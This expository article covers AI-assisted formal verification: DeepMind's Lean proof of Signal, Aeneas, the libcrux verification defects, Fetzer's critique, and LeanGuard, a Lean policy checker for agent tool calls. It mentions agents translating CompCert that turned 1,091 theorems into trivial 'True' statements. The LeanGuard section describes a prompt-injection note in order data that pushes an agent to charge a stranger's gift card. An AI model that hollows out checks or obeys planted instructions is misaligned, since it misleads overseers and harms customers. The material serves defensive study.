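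The induction works only because the definition of `Knows` contains no rule for reversing `next`. That omission is a modelling assumption. If somebody found a way to reverse the real function, the Lean theorem would still be valid, but real messages would be exposed.

Cryptographers call this a symbolic model, because it treats encryption as impossible to break without the right key. In a computational model, keys are strings of bits and the attacker may run any efficient program on them. A proof in this model shows that an attacker with a real chance of success could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Chaudhuri and colleagues give proofs of both kinds.

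### From the protocol to the processor

Most earlier proofs about cryptographic protocols covered only the design, but the code can contain mistakes that the design does not, and a compiler can introduce more. For instance, forward secrecy requires the phone to erase old keys, so a programmer may write a line that overwrites a key with zeros. If the program never reads that memory again, an optimising compiler can remove the line as useless. The running program then leaves the key in memory, even though the source code is correct.

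To reason about the running program, Lean needs a description of the processor. DeepMind used AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors, which most phones have. Another toy example, with two registers and two instructions, shows the idea:

```lean
structure Cpu where
  x0 : BitVec 64
  x1 : BitVec 64

inductive Instr where
  | add      -- put x0 + x1 in x0
  | clear    -- put 0 in x1

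def run (i : Instr) (c : Cpu) : Cpu :=
  match i with
  | .add   => { c with x0 := c.x0 + c.x1 }
  | .clear => { c with x1 := 0 }

theorem wiped (c : Cpu) :
    (run .clear (run .add c)).x0 = c.x0 + c.x1 ∧
    (run .clear (run .add c)).x1 = 0 := ⟨rfl, rfl⟩
```

The theorem states that after the two instructions, `x0` holds the sum and `x1` is empty, whatever the registers held before. If a compiler had dropped the `clear` instruction, nobody could prove that `x1` is empty. The `+` is addition on 64-bit numbers, which wraps around when the result is too large. A specification that required the true sum would need a precondition that the inputs are small enough to avoid this.

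The proof applies to the real chip only if `run` describes the chip correctly. Lean would still accept the theorem if the real `clear` instruction left `x1` unchanged. *LNSym*, an earlier Lean project that simulates Arm machine code, includes conformance tests for its model. The tests run only on a computer with an AArch64 processor. Such tests can catch an incorrectly described instruction, but only in the cases they cover.

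A processor model also limits which questions a theorem can address. In the toy model, instructions take no time, so no theorem about that model could rule out an attack that guesses a key by measuring how long encryption takes.

### How the agents and the experts divided the work

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that people first set the scope and wrote instructions for the different kinds of agent, which ran on a version of Gemini 4. The agents then wrote Lean definitions of the AArch64 instructions, the registers and memory, the system calls, and the behaviour of a Linux process. These definitions were not specific to Signal, so the team could reuse them for other programs.

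People and AI models then together translated Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every one. The prover agents started only after this review and worked without supervision. Like SafeVerify and Comparator, the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

About 1.2 million lines of the result are reasoning about the protocol, and 5.3 million lines connect that reasoning to the instructions in the compiled program. These add up to the paper's total of 6.5 million. (The summary line of DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, has only "over three million lines", which is hard to square with the paper.)

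The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines, containing the specifications and the processor model, whose correctness Lean cannot check. These make up 0.4% of the total. At ten seconds a line, a person could read them in 72 hours, though understanding them would take longer. Nobody needs to read the proofs, which would take about two years without a break at the same rate.

At the end, agents audited the whole development and marked about 1% of its 6.5 million lines for people to inspect. That is about 65,000 lines, so the marked part was probably larger than the 26,000 trusted lines. The audit is useful because a theorem can depend on a long chain of definitions. Lean checks that each definition is well formed, but somebody has to check that a definition called `Authenticated` describes authentication.

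### The limits of the theorem

The theorem is about one compiled program. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind wrapped part of libsignal in a small test program, or harness, that sets up two-person sessions and exchanges messages. The proof therefore doesn't cover group chats. The library code inside the harness is unmodified, but DeepMind compiled it for Linux on AArch64. An iPhone runs a different compilation of the same source, and proofs about one sequence of instructions don't carry over to another. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol, and headlines extended the result to WhatsApp, but the machine-code proofs don't apply to either app.

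The proofs inside the harness assume that the lowest layer of cryptography is correct. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that contracts and assumptions stand in for the components in that layer. A contract might state that a function correctly computes elliptic-curve multiplication. If that function has a bug, the contract is false and the security theorem may not hold for the real program. Such gaps between verified and unverified code have caused defects in other verified libraries.

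Other assumptions are mathematical, such as the hardness of the problems behind Signal's cryptography, which nobody has proved. Libnanews notes that under the published specification of PQXDH, Signal's "post-quantum" key agreement protocol, confidentiality can survive a quantum computer, but mutual authentication still depends on a classical assumption. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could therefore impersonate a contact in a new conversation, even if they couldn't read old ones.

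Post-compromise security relies on fresh keys, which help only once a thief has lost access. If spyware stays on the phone, it can copy each new key as it arrives or read the screen. Tom's Hardware adds that a malicious version of the app could copy messages before encrypting them, and a proof about libsignal would not detect this.

Authentication is also narrower than it sounds, because it ties a message to a cryptographic key and not to a person. Signal users can compare a "safety number" to check that they have each other's real keys, but few people bother. In March 2025, a senior American official mistakenly added a journalist to a Signal group where he and other senior officials were planning an air strike. The encryption worked as it should, and only members of the group received the messages. Nobody would expect a cryptographic library to prevent this mistake, but when people call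 a conversation private, they also mean that nobody was added to it by accident.

### Two old bugs

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it analysed. This could mean that the code is good, or that the specifications were too weak to exclude its flaws. To test whether the system could tell good code from bad, the researchers put two real bugs that Signal had fixed earlier back into an isolated copy of its code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

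Proving that the buggy versions violate their specifications is stronger than failing to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. It also shows that the specifications aren't vacuous, since any code satisfies a vacuous specification and, as long as Lean is consistent, nobody could then prove a violation. The specifications therefore exclude at least these two mistakes. Programmers made both mistakes while writing real code, so they are better evidence than errors that a researcher invents for a test, like the negated theorems in claimcheck's data.

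Still, there were only two bugs, and the researchers knew what they were. Someone writing a specification for code with a famous old bug will probably make sure it covers that bug. A more demanding test would let outsiders insert bugs after the specifications were final, without telling anyone what they had changed. Even that would miss some errors in the processor model. If the model described an instruction wrongly, a bug that depended on the instruction's real behaviour would go undetected in both the original and the altered program.

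The absence of new bugs is less surprising given how much attention the protocol had already received. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the verification company Cryspen analysed PQXDH with Signal after it was published in 2023 and helped improve it. The two then worked together on the post-quantum ratchet, from the start of the design through to the code.

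### Why the specifications took most of the effort

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. Lahiri predicted this for AI-written software in general. It is more striking for Signal because the team had far more to work from than a few sentences of English. Signal publishes detailed descriptions of its protocol, and researchers have studied it for a decade.

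They also call writing specifications against real code "a stress test for the literature". Forward secrecy shows why published definitions can fail to fit a program. The simple definition is that once a phone has moved on to the next key, a thief can't read earlier messages. But messages sometimes arrive out of order. If the fifth message arrives before the fourth, the recipient's phone has to keep the key for the fourth until it arrives, and a thief who copies the phone's memory in the meantime can read the fourth message. The simple definition is therefore false for any messaging app that tolerates delays. A correct specification has to make an exception for messages still on their way, but not one so broad that a phone that never deletes its keys would satisfy it.

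DeepMind chose not to let the agents write such definitions on their own, although they could have. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the project's leaders, told Wired that he didn't want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. His solution was to have AI help draft the specifications and experts approve them.

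Expert approval gives limited protection, since experts had also reviewed CLEVER's references, half of which were wrong. DeepMind's 26,000 lines had a further check, because the agents' proofs had to use every definition that mattered. This helps people notice when a specification is too strict, since the proof then tends to be impossible. But a specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nobody has a reason to look for the fault. Comparison with an independently written specification, the method that worked best in the CLEVER audit, could expose such faults. DeepMind has published its Lean code, so another team could write its own version of the four properties and try to prove the two equivalent.

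### Aeneas and proofs about source code

Many projects verify the source code and leave the compiler out. One tool for this is Aeneas, which translates programs from Rust, the language of libsignal, into Lean. For a function that adds one to a number, the Rust code and a slightly simplified translation look like this:

```rust
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

```lean
def add_one (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1#u32
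```

The Rust function changes `x` in place. Lean has no such operation, so the translation takes the old value and returns the new one. This is valid because, while a Rust function has permission to change `x`, no other part of the program may read or change it. The Rust compiler enforces this rule, and Aeneas relies on it to leave memory out of the translation altogether. The translation is therefore an ordinary function, and people and AI models can prove theorems about it much as they would in mathematics. It uses `Result` because adding one to the largest 32-bit number fails, so a proof about `add_one` needs the precondition that `x` is smaller than that number.

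Microsoft uses Aeneas on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. In June 2025 the company announced that it would write new algorithms in Rust and verify them. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that deployed code seldom looks like the algorithm in a standard, because programmers have rearranged it for speed and for different processors. The proofs show that the rearranged code still computes what the standard prescribes.

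AI has made this sort of proof cheap. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), coding agents proved about 5,100 theorems about algorithms including SHA-3 and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method that Signal's ratchet also uses. The proofs came to 125,000 lines and cost an average of a few dollars per line of Rust. Claude Opus 4.6, the first model the project tried, completed most of them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) used Verus instead of Lean on curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal relies on. Its AI system wrote the proofs and all the internal specifications in 11.4 hours for $467. But people had supplied the contracts for the library's public functions and a set of trusted definitions and facts, so the system had to produce only what a checker can judge.

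These algorithms are close to the layer that DeepMind's proofs cover with contracts, so the two kinds of work could eventually be combined. But a theorem about Rust source satisfies a contract about machine instructions only if someone shows that the compiler preserved the source's meaning. For Verus proofs, which Lean cannot check, a person would also have to compare the contracts in the two languages.

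A proof about the source code, unlike one about the binary, covers every processor the program is compiled for, and its statements mention the variables and functions that programmers know. It also usually remains valid after a compiler update. But its trusted base includes the compiler and, for Aeneas, the translator. Some properties also cannot be expressed after translation. For example, the Lean version of `add_one` has no memory, so nobody can state in it that the program has erased a key.

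A proof about the binary removes the compiler from the trusted base and can refer to memory directly. But compiling the program again with other settings produces a different binary, and some or all of the proof has to change too. *SafeJIT* (2026), which verifies a program that itself generates machine code, limits this work by compiling each code generator as a separate function, so after a change to one, Lean mostly has to recheck that function's proof. It still has separate proofs for two types of processor, of 221,000 and 264,000 lines.

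Signal Shot is a public project to verify both Signal's protocol and the entire app in Lean, using Aeneas to translate the Rust code. The Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the organisation that develops Lean launched it on April 20, 2026, at a workshop in Paris that Bhargavan (2026) describes in *Software Verification in Lean*. The project is much broader than DeepMind's work because the app includes group chats, storage and everything on the screen, which have no standard definition of correctness. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that they had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller pieces of the code, and Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) identifies that earlier work as part of Signal Shot.

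### From person-years to weeks

The effort needed to verify software is usually judged against seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that the C code meets its specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, almost half of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. CompCert, the verified C compiler, took about six person-years. Tom's Hardware gives both figures as years rather than person-years, which makes the projects sound much slower than they were, since several people worked on each at once.

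The seL4 proof originally covered only the C source code. Researchers later extended it to the binary with a program that checked the compiler's output against the C. Compiling with CompCert is another option, because its proof covers every program it compiles. Anything proved about a C program therefore also holds for the instructions that CompCert produces from it. This option isn't available for libsignal, which is written in Rust, because CompCert does not compile Rust.

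If all nine people who signed the AlphaProof Code paper had worked on it full-time for the four weeks, they would have spent about 0.7 person-years. The comparison with seL4 favors DeepMind because this figure excludes the development of the agents, the earlier work on Signal's code, and the computing bill, which Google has declined to disclose. Even so, a tenfold or greater reduction in effort is probably real, and other projects report similar savings. Lean's slides describe a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move that took 27 working days with Claude's help instead of an estimated five to six months. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, although, unlike CompCert's first developers, they had a finished proof to follow.

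Line counts are a poor measure of this work. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, while SafeJIT needed 75, partly because its proofs go down to machine code for two processors and partly because its developers kept making the program faster. SafeJIT's ratio was 45 before they added most of the optimisations. AI-written proofs also tend to be longer than necessary, as the Riemann proof showed. DeepMind's 6.5 million lines might also shrink a great deal without changing the theorem.

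Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before the method works for all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. A more immediate question for Signal is whether the proof can keep up with updates. The seL4 team could spend years on its proof partly because a kernel changes slowly. A messaging library changes all the time, and the November theorem does not cover the binary in each new release. Signal could ship every version with a proof if agents can repair it overnight for a few hundred dollars, but if each repair takes another four weeks, most users will be running unverified code.

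## Libcrux and defects found in verified software

Cryspen, the company that worked with Signal on its post-quantum ratchet, also created libcrux, an open-source library of cryptographic algorithms in Rust. An older description of libcrux calls it "a formally verified cryptographic library". In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who runs the consultancy Symbolic Software, began publishing posts about errors in libcrux and a related library. Some were in unverified code, but others were in the specifications and proofs.

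Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen's reputation rests on verified software. Symbolic Software sells security audits and formal verification, and in May it released a competitor to the related library. In June Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off, CE Labs, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026). Some of Kobeissi's posts now refer to Cryspen itself as CE Labs.

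### F*, hax and skipped proofs

Cryspen verifies much of its newer code by using hax to translate Rust into F*, a programming language with dependent types. F* then checks the translation against a specification. A type in F* can include a condition, as a Lean subtype does. For example, `i: nat {i < 16}` in F* means the same as `{ i : Nat // i < 16 }` in Lean. But F* mostly checks these conditions with an SMT solver (Z3), as Dafny does, instead of a small kernel.

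F* also lets programmers skip proofs. The command `admit` works like Lean's `sorry`, and a fact declared without proof becomes an axiom. A build setting can make F* accept everything in a file that it would otherwise send to the solver. Programmers use this setting because some files take a long time to check.

### Two wrong formulas and a false lemma

Two of the errors are in the specification of ML-KEM, the post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3328 to a few bits before sending them, and the recipient expands them again. To expand a number `x` of `d` bits, the official standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division rounds down, so a program has to add half the divisor first. Libcrux's specification added 1664 instead. In Lean, the two formulas are:

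```lean
def standard (d x : Nat) : Nat := (3329 * x + 2 ^ (d - 1)) / 2 ^ d
def libcrux  (d x : Nat) : Nat := (3329 * x + 1664) / 2 ^ d

example : standard 1 0 = 0   := rfl
example : libcrux  1 0 = 832 := rfl
```

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is correct in the formula for shrinking, which divides by 3329 and appears just above in the same file, so somebody probably copied it from there. For 11-bit numbers, the specification's formula agrees with the standard's on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* exaggerates when it claims that the two disagree on every input.

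The other specification error is in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by first applying a transform that replaces their 256 coefficients with 256 other numbers. The product must go through the inverse transform before it can be added to an ordinary polynomial. The specification omitted the inverse transform in one place, so it added transformed values to ordinary coefficients. The decryption formula, about thirty lines below, applies the inverse transform correctly.

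A more informative type would have prevented this mistake:

```lean
inductive Form where
  | ordinary
  | transformed

structure Poly (f : Form) where
  value : Fin 256 → Nat

def add {f : Form} (p q : Poly f) : Poly f :=
  ⟨fun i => (p.value i + q.value i) % 3329⟩
```

`add` accepts two polynomials only if they have the same form, so Lean would reject the faulty line. Libcrux's specification evidently gave both forms the same type.

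The Rust code was correct in both places, so neither error affected anyone's messages. A proof attempt would have exposed both errors, because correct code can't satisfy a formula that demands a different answer. But the build setting skipped the file that should have linked the encryption code to the specification, even though Cryspen's status document listed that file as verified. In CLEVER, by contrast, many wrong references were too weak, so proofs succeeded without exposing the errors.

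The third defect Symbolic Software reported is a lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes. These numbers range from 0 to 4095, but the lemma states that each fits in a single bit. A developer apparently copied it from the function for one-bit numbers and forgot to change the 1 to 12. The commit that introduced it was meant to replace an `admit` with a real proof. Cryspen's status document again listed the file as verified for correctness, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax". The default build skipped the file because it was slow to check, and Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned the check on.

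A skipped check like this is easy to overlook because the build setting does not appear in the proof, whereas Lean's `#print axioms` would have revealed a `sorry`.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) adds a similar case from ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. The F* definition of a processor's multiplication instruction takes two numbers, `x` and `y`, but returns `x` times `x`. Several axioms about the instruction describe proper multiplication, so they contradict the definition. Symbolic Software concludes that F* would accept incorrect code. This overstates the practical danger, because another setting hides the definition from the solver, which uses only the axioms. A proof that explicitly opened the definition could still derive a contradiction.

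AI agents can make many such mistakes at once. When agents translated CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean, they initially rendered 1,091 theorem statements as `True`, a proposition with a one-word proof. *CompCert4Lean* reports that the project still built without errors. Other agents found the empty statements by comparing the translation with the Rocq original, before anyone had done much work on the proofs.

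### Faults in the code around the proofs

Most of the defects that affected running programs were in code without proofs. SHA-3, a hash function that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, runs faster on Arm processors with a special instruction. For processors without it, libcrux had a handwritten substitute, which passed the wrong arguments and produced wrong hashes. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) lists incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures as the results. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) says that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had reported in November 2025 that the same seed produced different keys on two machines.

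The same post describes a fault in the related library hpke-rs, which uses a 32-bit counter to number the messages it encrypts. The encryption is safe only if no number repeats under the same key. When the counter runs out after about 4.3 billion messages, a debug build, which programmers use for testing, stops with an error. A release build goes back to zero and starts reusing numbers, which can let an attacker decrypt messages. Another function crashed the program when it received a damaged message. The verified decryption routine inside it correctly returned an error, but the unverified code around it turned the error into a crash, and the code to handle the error properly was commented out on the next line.

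One of the ML-DSA faults was a security check that could never reject a signature. The standard requires a verifier to reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994, and the encoding allows nothing above 131,072. Libcrux used 262,066 because somebody had doubled a constant, and no encoded number could be that large. An honest signer never exceeds the correct limit, but a malicious one could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected. Cryspen fixed this on March 4 and credited the person who reported it.

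*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the total to thirteen defects, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine had caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. It involved the order in which different versions of the code stored bytes.

### Cryspen's answer

Cryspen replied on February 12, before Kobeissi had published any of the four defects in specifications and proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen co-founder Bhargavan (2026) argues that verified software still contains bugs, nearly always found in the unverified parts. Bhargavan lists what libcrux users have to trust: the unverified modules, the system libraries, the Rust compiler, hax and F*. Bhargavan also warns that libcrux is a pre-release library, takes personal responsibility for the faulty SHA-3 substitute, and promises more precise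 documentation.

Bhargavan cites HACL*, an older F* library used in Firefox and Linux, as evidence. It has 135,000 lines of code generated from 245,000 lines of F*. In nine years of use, most of the reported bugs were in about 1,800 lines of handwritten C that adapt the library to different computers. Twice, however, its developers found an error in a specification and had to change the code as well as the proofs. These two cases are more serious than the wrong formulas in libcrux because the verified code did the wrong thing.

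Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". This remained true in a narrow sense after Kobeissi's later posts, because none of the four defects made a program misbehave. But some of the files that Cryspen called verified had never gone through the full check, so the proofs can't be credited with the absence of bugs in those files. Bhargavan's post also states that every change to a Cryspen project must pass verification again before anyone merges it, which is hard to reconcile with a default build that skipped slow files.

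The two sides also quarrelled about conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then merged the same fixes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Cryspen's security advisory of February 12, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, credits Kobeissi with two of the reports. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that takes Kobeissi's side, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes someone who thought Kobeissi's conduct was out of proportion. The quarrel doesn't affect whether the formulas were wrong, which anyone can check against the standard.

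A newer description of libcrux no longer calls the whole library verified. It distinguishes between code from HACL* and code verified with hax, and warns that the interfaces around the HACL* code may have no proofs.

### When the model differs from the program

F* checks the translation that hax produces, not the Rust program itself. In *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026), Kobeissi looks for programs that behave differently from their translations. The examples are deliberately constructed, and none is a defect in libcrux.

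In hax's model, adding two numbers whose sum is too large stops the program, as it does in a debug build. In a release build, the sum wraps around and the program continues with a wrong number. F* proves that the sum cannot overflow if the inputs meet the function's precondition. But if unverified code calls the function with larger inputs, the release build returns a wrong answer, which is impossible in the model. The counter in hpke-rs shows that this difference matters in practice, although Cryspen had not verified that code.

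Another example is how hax handles `while` loops. To prove that a loop ends, F* needs a number that gets smaller on every pass. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax fills in the constant 0, and F* then has to prove that 0 is less than 0. That proof fails, so F* can't prove anything useful about the loop. This failure is safe if people notice it, but Kobeissi objects that projects tend to respond by skipping the file.

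Hax also has a command, `assume!`, that adds an axiom without checking it. Kobeissi wrote a function that sets a bit to 1 and then assumes that it is 0. F* reported that it had verified everything, just as Lean would after someone added the axiom that every number is at most 80.

Kobeissi also credits hax with genuine proofs for simple arithmetic and loops of fixed length, where F* rejects code that violates its stated result. A one-line change would fix the default for loops, but closing other gaps would require hax to start from a later stage of the Rust compiler, as Aeneas does.

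### Earlier searches for bugs in verified systems

Two older studies looked for such defects systematically. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three programs that keep data consistent across several computers: IronFleet, verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both verified in Rocq. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers and others caused wrong results.

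All 16 bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, or the ordinary code that connects a verified program to the network and disk. According to a passage quoted in a mailing-list post (Faria 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*), more than eight months of work turned up no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. The researchers then built a tool to test the parts where the bugs had occurred, and it could find 13 of the 16 automatically.

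The study contrasts this with the many protocol bugs known from unverified systems. Jones (2017) objected in the same thread that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent as much effort on another technique, such as testing. No such comparison exists for these three programs, so the study shows where proofs work but not whether they are worth the effort.

CompCert allows a fairer comparison, because the same researchers tested it in the same way as its unverified competitors. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had miscompiled the program. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested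 produced wrong code at some point.

CompCert also had wrong-code bugs at first, but they were outside the proof. Several were in the unverified part that reads C source text. Others came from the model of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. One PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for one of its numbers, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction that doesn't exist on the real processor.

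Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the stages of CompCert that optimise a program, though all the other compilers had bugs there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith couldn't find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. A reader quoted their passage about this on the blog of Richard Lipton, a co-author of the 1979 attack on program verification, in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

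### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that nobody reads proofs about programs. James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, agreed with their conclusion but not their reasoning. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that such proofs could not guarantee how a computer behaves, no matter how many people read them.

Fetzer's argument depends on two meanings of "program". In one sense, a program is a text for an abstract machine, whose behaviour people define. If they define `add` as putting the sum of two registers in the first register, then it does, and a proof about the program can be conclusive. In the other sense, a program causes a physical machine to act. Only observation can show whether a particular chip puts the sum in the register, and past observations can't guarantee the next result, since the chip may have a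 design fault or overheat. A proof about the physical machine has to assume that the machine works as described, and it is no more certain than that assumption. Fetzer concluded that nobody could ever prove that a running computer will do what its program requires.

Ten computer scientists wrote a letter protesting that the journal should not have published the article. Others pointed out that the argument applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation describes an idealised bridge, and nobody thinks it pointless just because real steel can have hidden flaws.

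A better reply is that a proof moves doubt to a place where people can deal with it. Before the proof, an error could be anywhere in the program. Afterwards it has to be in one of the assumptions, and people can list and test those. Bhargavan makes this argument for HACL*, whose reviewers can concentrate on the small part without proofs. Each type of fault described above has a test that exposes it:

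| Place of the fault | Example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | ML-KEM formula that expands 0 to 832 | One worked example from the standard |
| Unproved step | Lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Running F* on the file with its checks on |
| Translation into a model | Sums that stop the program in the model but wrap around in a release build | Running the release build on large inputs |
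| Surrounding code | Substitute instruction that corrupted SHA-3 | Running the same test on a second type of processor |
| Compiler or hardware | PowerPC instruction with too large a number | Compiling random programs |

Fetzer was right that no theorem in F* or Lean is about an actual chip, and CompCert's PowerPC bugs illustrate this. But most of the libcrux defects have nothing to do with physical machines. A wrong constant, a missing inverse transform and a false lemma are errors in abstract mathematics, where Fetzer accepted that proof works. The SHA-3 substitute was an ordinary programming mistake that a proof could have covered, although it appeared to depend on the hardware.

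The two older studies support the reply. Almost all the bugs were in places the proofs did not cover, and a tool that tested only those places found most of the bugs in the distributed systems. The AI-written Signal proof, with its 26,000 trusted lines, relies on the same reasoning.

Libcrux shows that the list of assumptions has to be accurate. Cryspen updated its list by hand, and the list described files as verified when the build had skipped their proofs. A reviewer who believed it would have looked for bugs elsewhere. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs after each change. A list that the proof assistant generates, like Lean's list of axioms, can't fall out of date in this way, but it would not reveal a problem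 like CompCert's missing 16-bit limit, which was neither an axiom nor a skipped proof. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler to reject such instructions, and it did when Csmith triggered the bug.

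## LeanGuard and rules for an agent's actions

The function `mkRefund` checked each refund an AI agent proposed only by comparing its amount with what the customer had paid. A real shop's rules also depend on who is asking, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent has already done.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system for rules of this kind. LeanGuard sits between an agent and its tools, which are programs the agent can call for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. It checks each proposed call against a policy written in Lean and runs the tool only if the policy allows the call. The agent writes no Lean and supplies no proof.

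### One exchange from proposal to approval

Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item for a more expensive one. The order data that the agent reads contains a planted note, which claims that the customer has already approved the exchange and names someone else's gift card as payment for the price difference. An agent without a guard may follow the note without asking the customer.

LeanGuard treats the agent's call as only a proposal. It takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts the policy needs, such as who placed the order, whether it has arrived and which payment methods are on the account. Text that a tool returns never counts as evidence, so the note can't change these facts, though it may mislead the language model.

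LeanGuard then evaluates the rules. The rules on ownership and delivery hold because the order belongs to the customer and has arrived. Two others fail because the gift card isn't on the account and the shop has no record that the customer confirmed the exchange. LeanGuard denies the call and reports the failed rules to the agent, with a hint to ask the customer.

The customer now sees the exact exchange on a screen that the agent doesn't control, and confirms it. The confirmation is valid once, and only for the same action, arguments and database state. When the agent proposes the exchange again, with a payment method from the account, LeanGuard allows it.

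LeanGuard records the call before it runs the tool. If the tool's reply gets lost and the agent tries again, LeanGuard denies the second attempt because the record shows that an exchange may already have happened. This prevents the error that the `OrderRefund` type allowed when a database update was slow.

### Rules about the present and the past

The simplest rules are state predicates, which are Lean functions that test current facts, such as whether an order has arrived. Other rules concern earlier events. A shop may want its agent to read an order before changing it, and to exchange each order only once. A simplified version is:

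```lean
inductive Event where
  | login
  | logout
  | read (order : Nat)
  | exchange (order : Nat)
deriving DecidableEq

def once (p : Event → Bool) (past : List Event) : Bool := past.any p

def since (p q : Event → Bool) : List Event → Bool
  | []        => false
  | e :: past => q e || (p e && since p q past)

def mayExchange (order : Nat) (past : List Event) : Bool :=
  since (· != .logout) (· == .login) past &&
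  once (· == .read order) past &&
  !once (· == .exchange order) past

example : mayExchange 7 [.read 7, .login] = true := by decide
example : mayExchange 7 [.read 8, .login] = false := by decide
example : mayExchange 7 [.exchange 7, .read 7, .login] = false := by decide
```

The list `past` contains the earlier events, newest first. `once p` is true if some earlier event matches `p`. `since p q` is true if an event matching `q` has happened and every event after it matches `p`. The agent may therefore exchange an order if the customer has logged in and not logged out since, the agent has read that order, and nobody has exchanged it yet. The second example fails because the agent read order 8 instead of order 7.

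LeanGuard has these two operators and a third, `previous`, which looks only at the last relevant event. A policy author can give each operator a time limit, for instance to accept only confirmations from the last ten minutes. The author can also restrict an operator to events about the same customer, conversation or order, because `previous` might otherwise look at an event about somebody else's order.

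A policy attaches rules to tools in three roles. A permit makes a call possible, a requirement adds a condition that the call must meet, and a forbid blocks it. The decision `D` on a context `c` is:

```text
D(c) = allow  ⇔   ⋁ p(c)  ∧  ⋀ r(c)  ∧  ⋀ ¬f(c)  ∧  ErrorFree(c)
                 p ∈ P      r ∈ R      f ∈ F
```

The context consists of the proposed call, the facts from the database and the record of earlier events. `P`, `R` and `F` are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to it. LeanGuard allows a call if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and none of the relevant rules produced an error. An agent can't use a tool that no permit covers. Forbids are mostly a convenience, since requiring the opposite has the same effect, and the policies in one of the two experiments don't use them.

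The last condition covers missing data. Suppose a forbid rule blocks refunds to frozen accounts, and the database returns no status for an account. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call, which engineers call failing closed. A program that treated it as "not frozen" would let the refund through.

### The soundness theorem and its two conditions

The program that evaluates these rules could itself contain mistakes, especially where time limits and several operators combine. Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of a policy a second time, in LeanLTL, an existing Lean library for temporal logic, which is a logic of statements about sequences of events. They proved that the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the LeanLTL version, for every formula and every history. The soundness theorem for the whole decision is then:

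```text
∀ P c,  D_P(c) = allow  →  c ⊨ P
```

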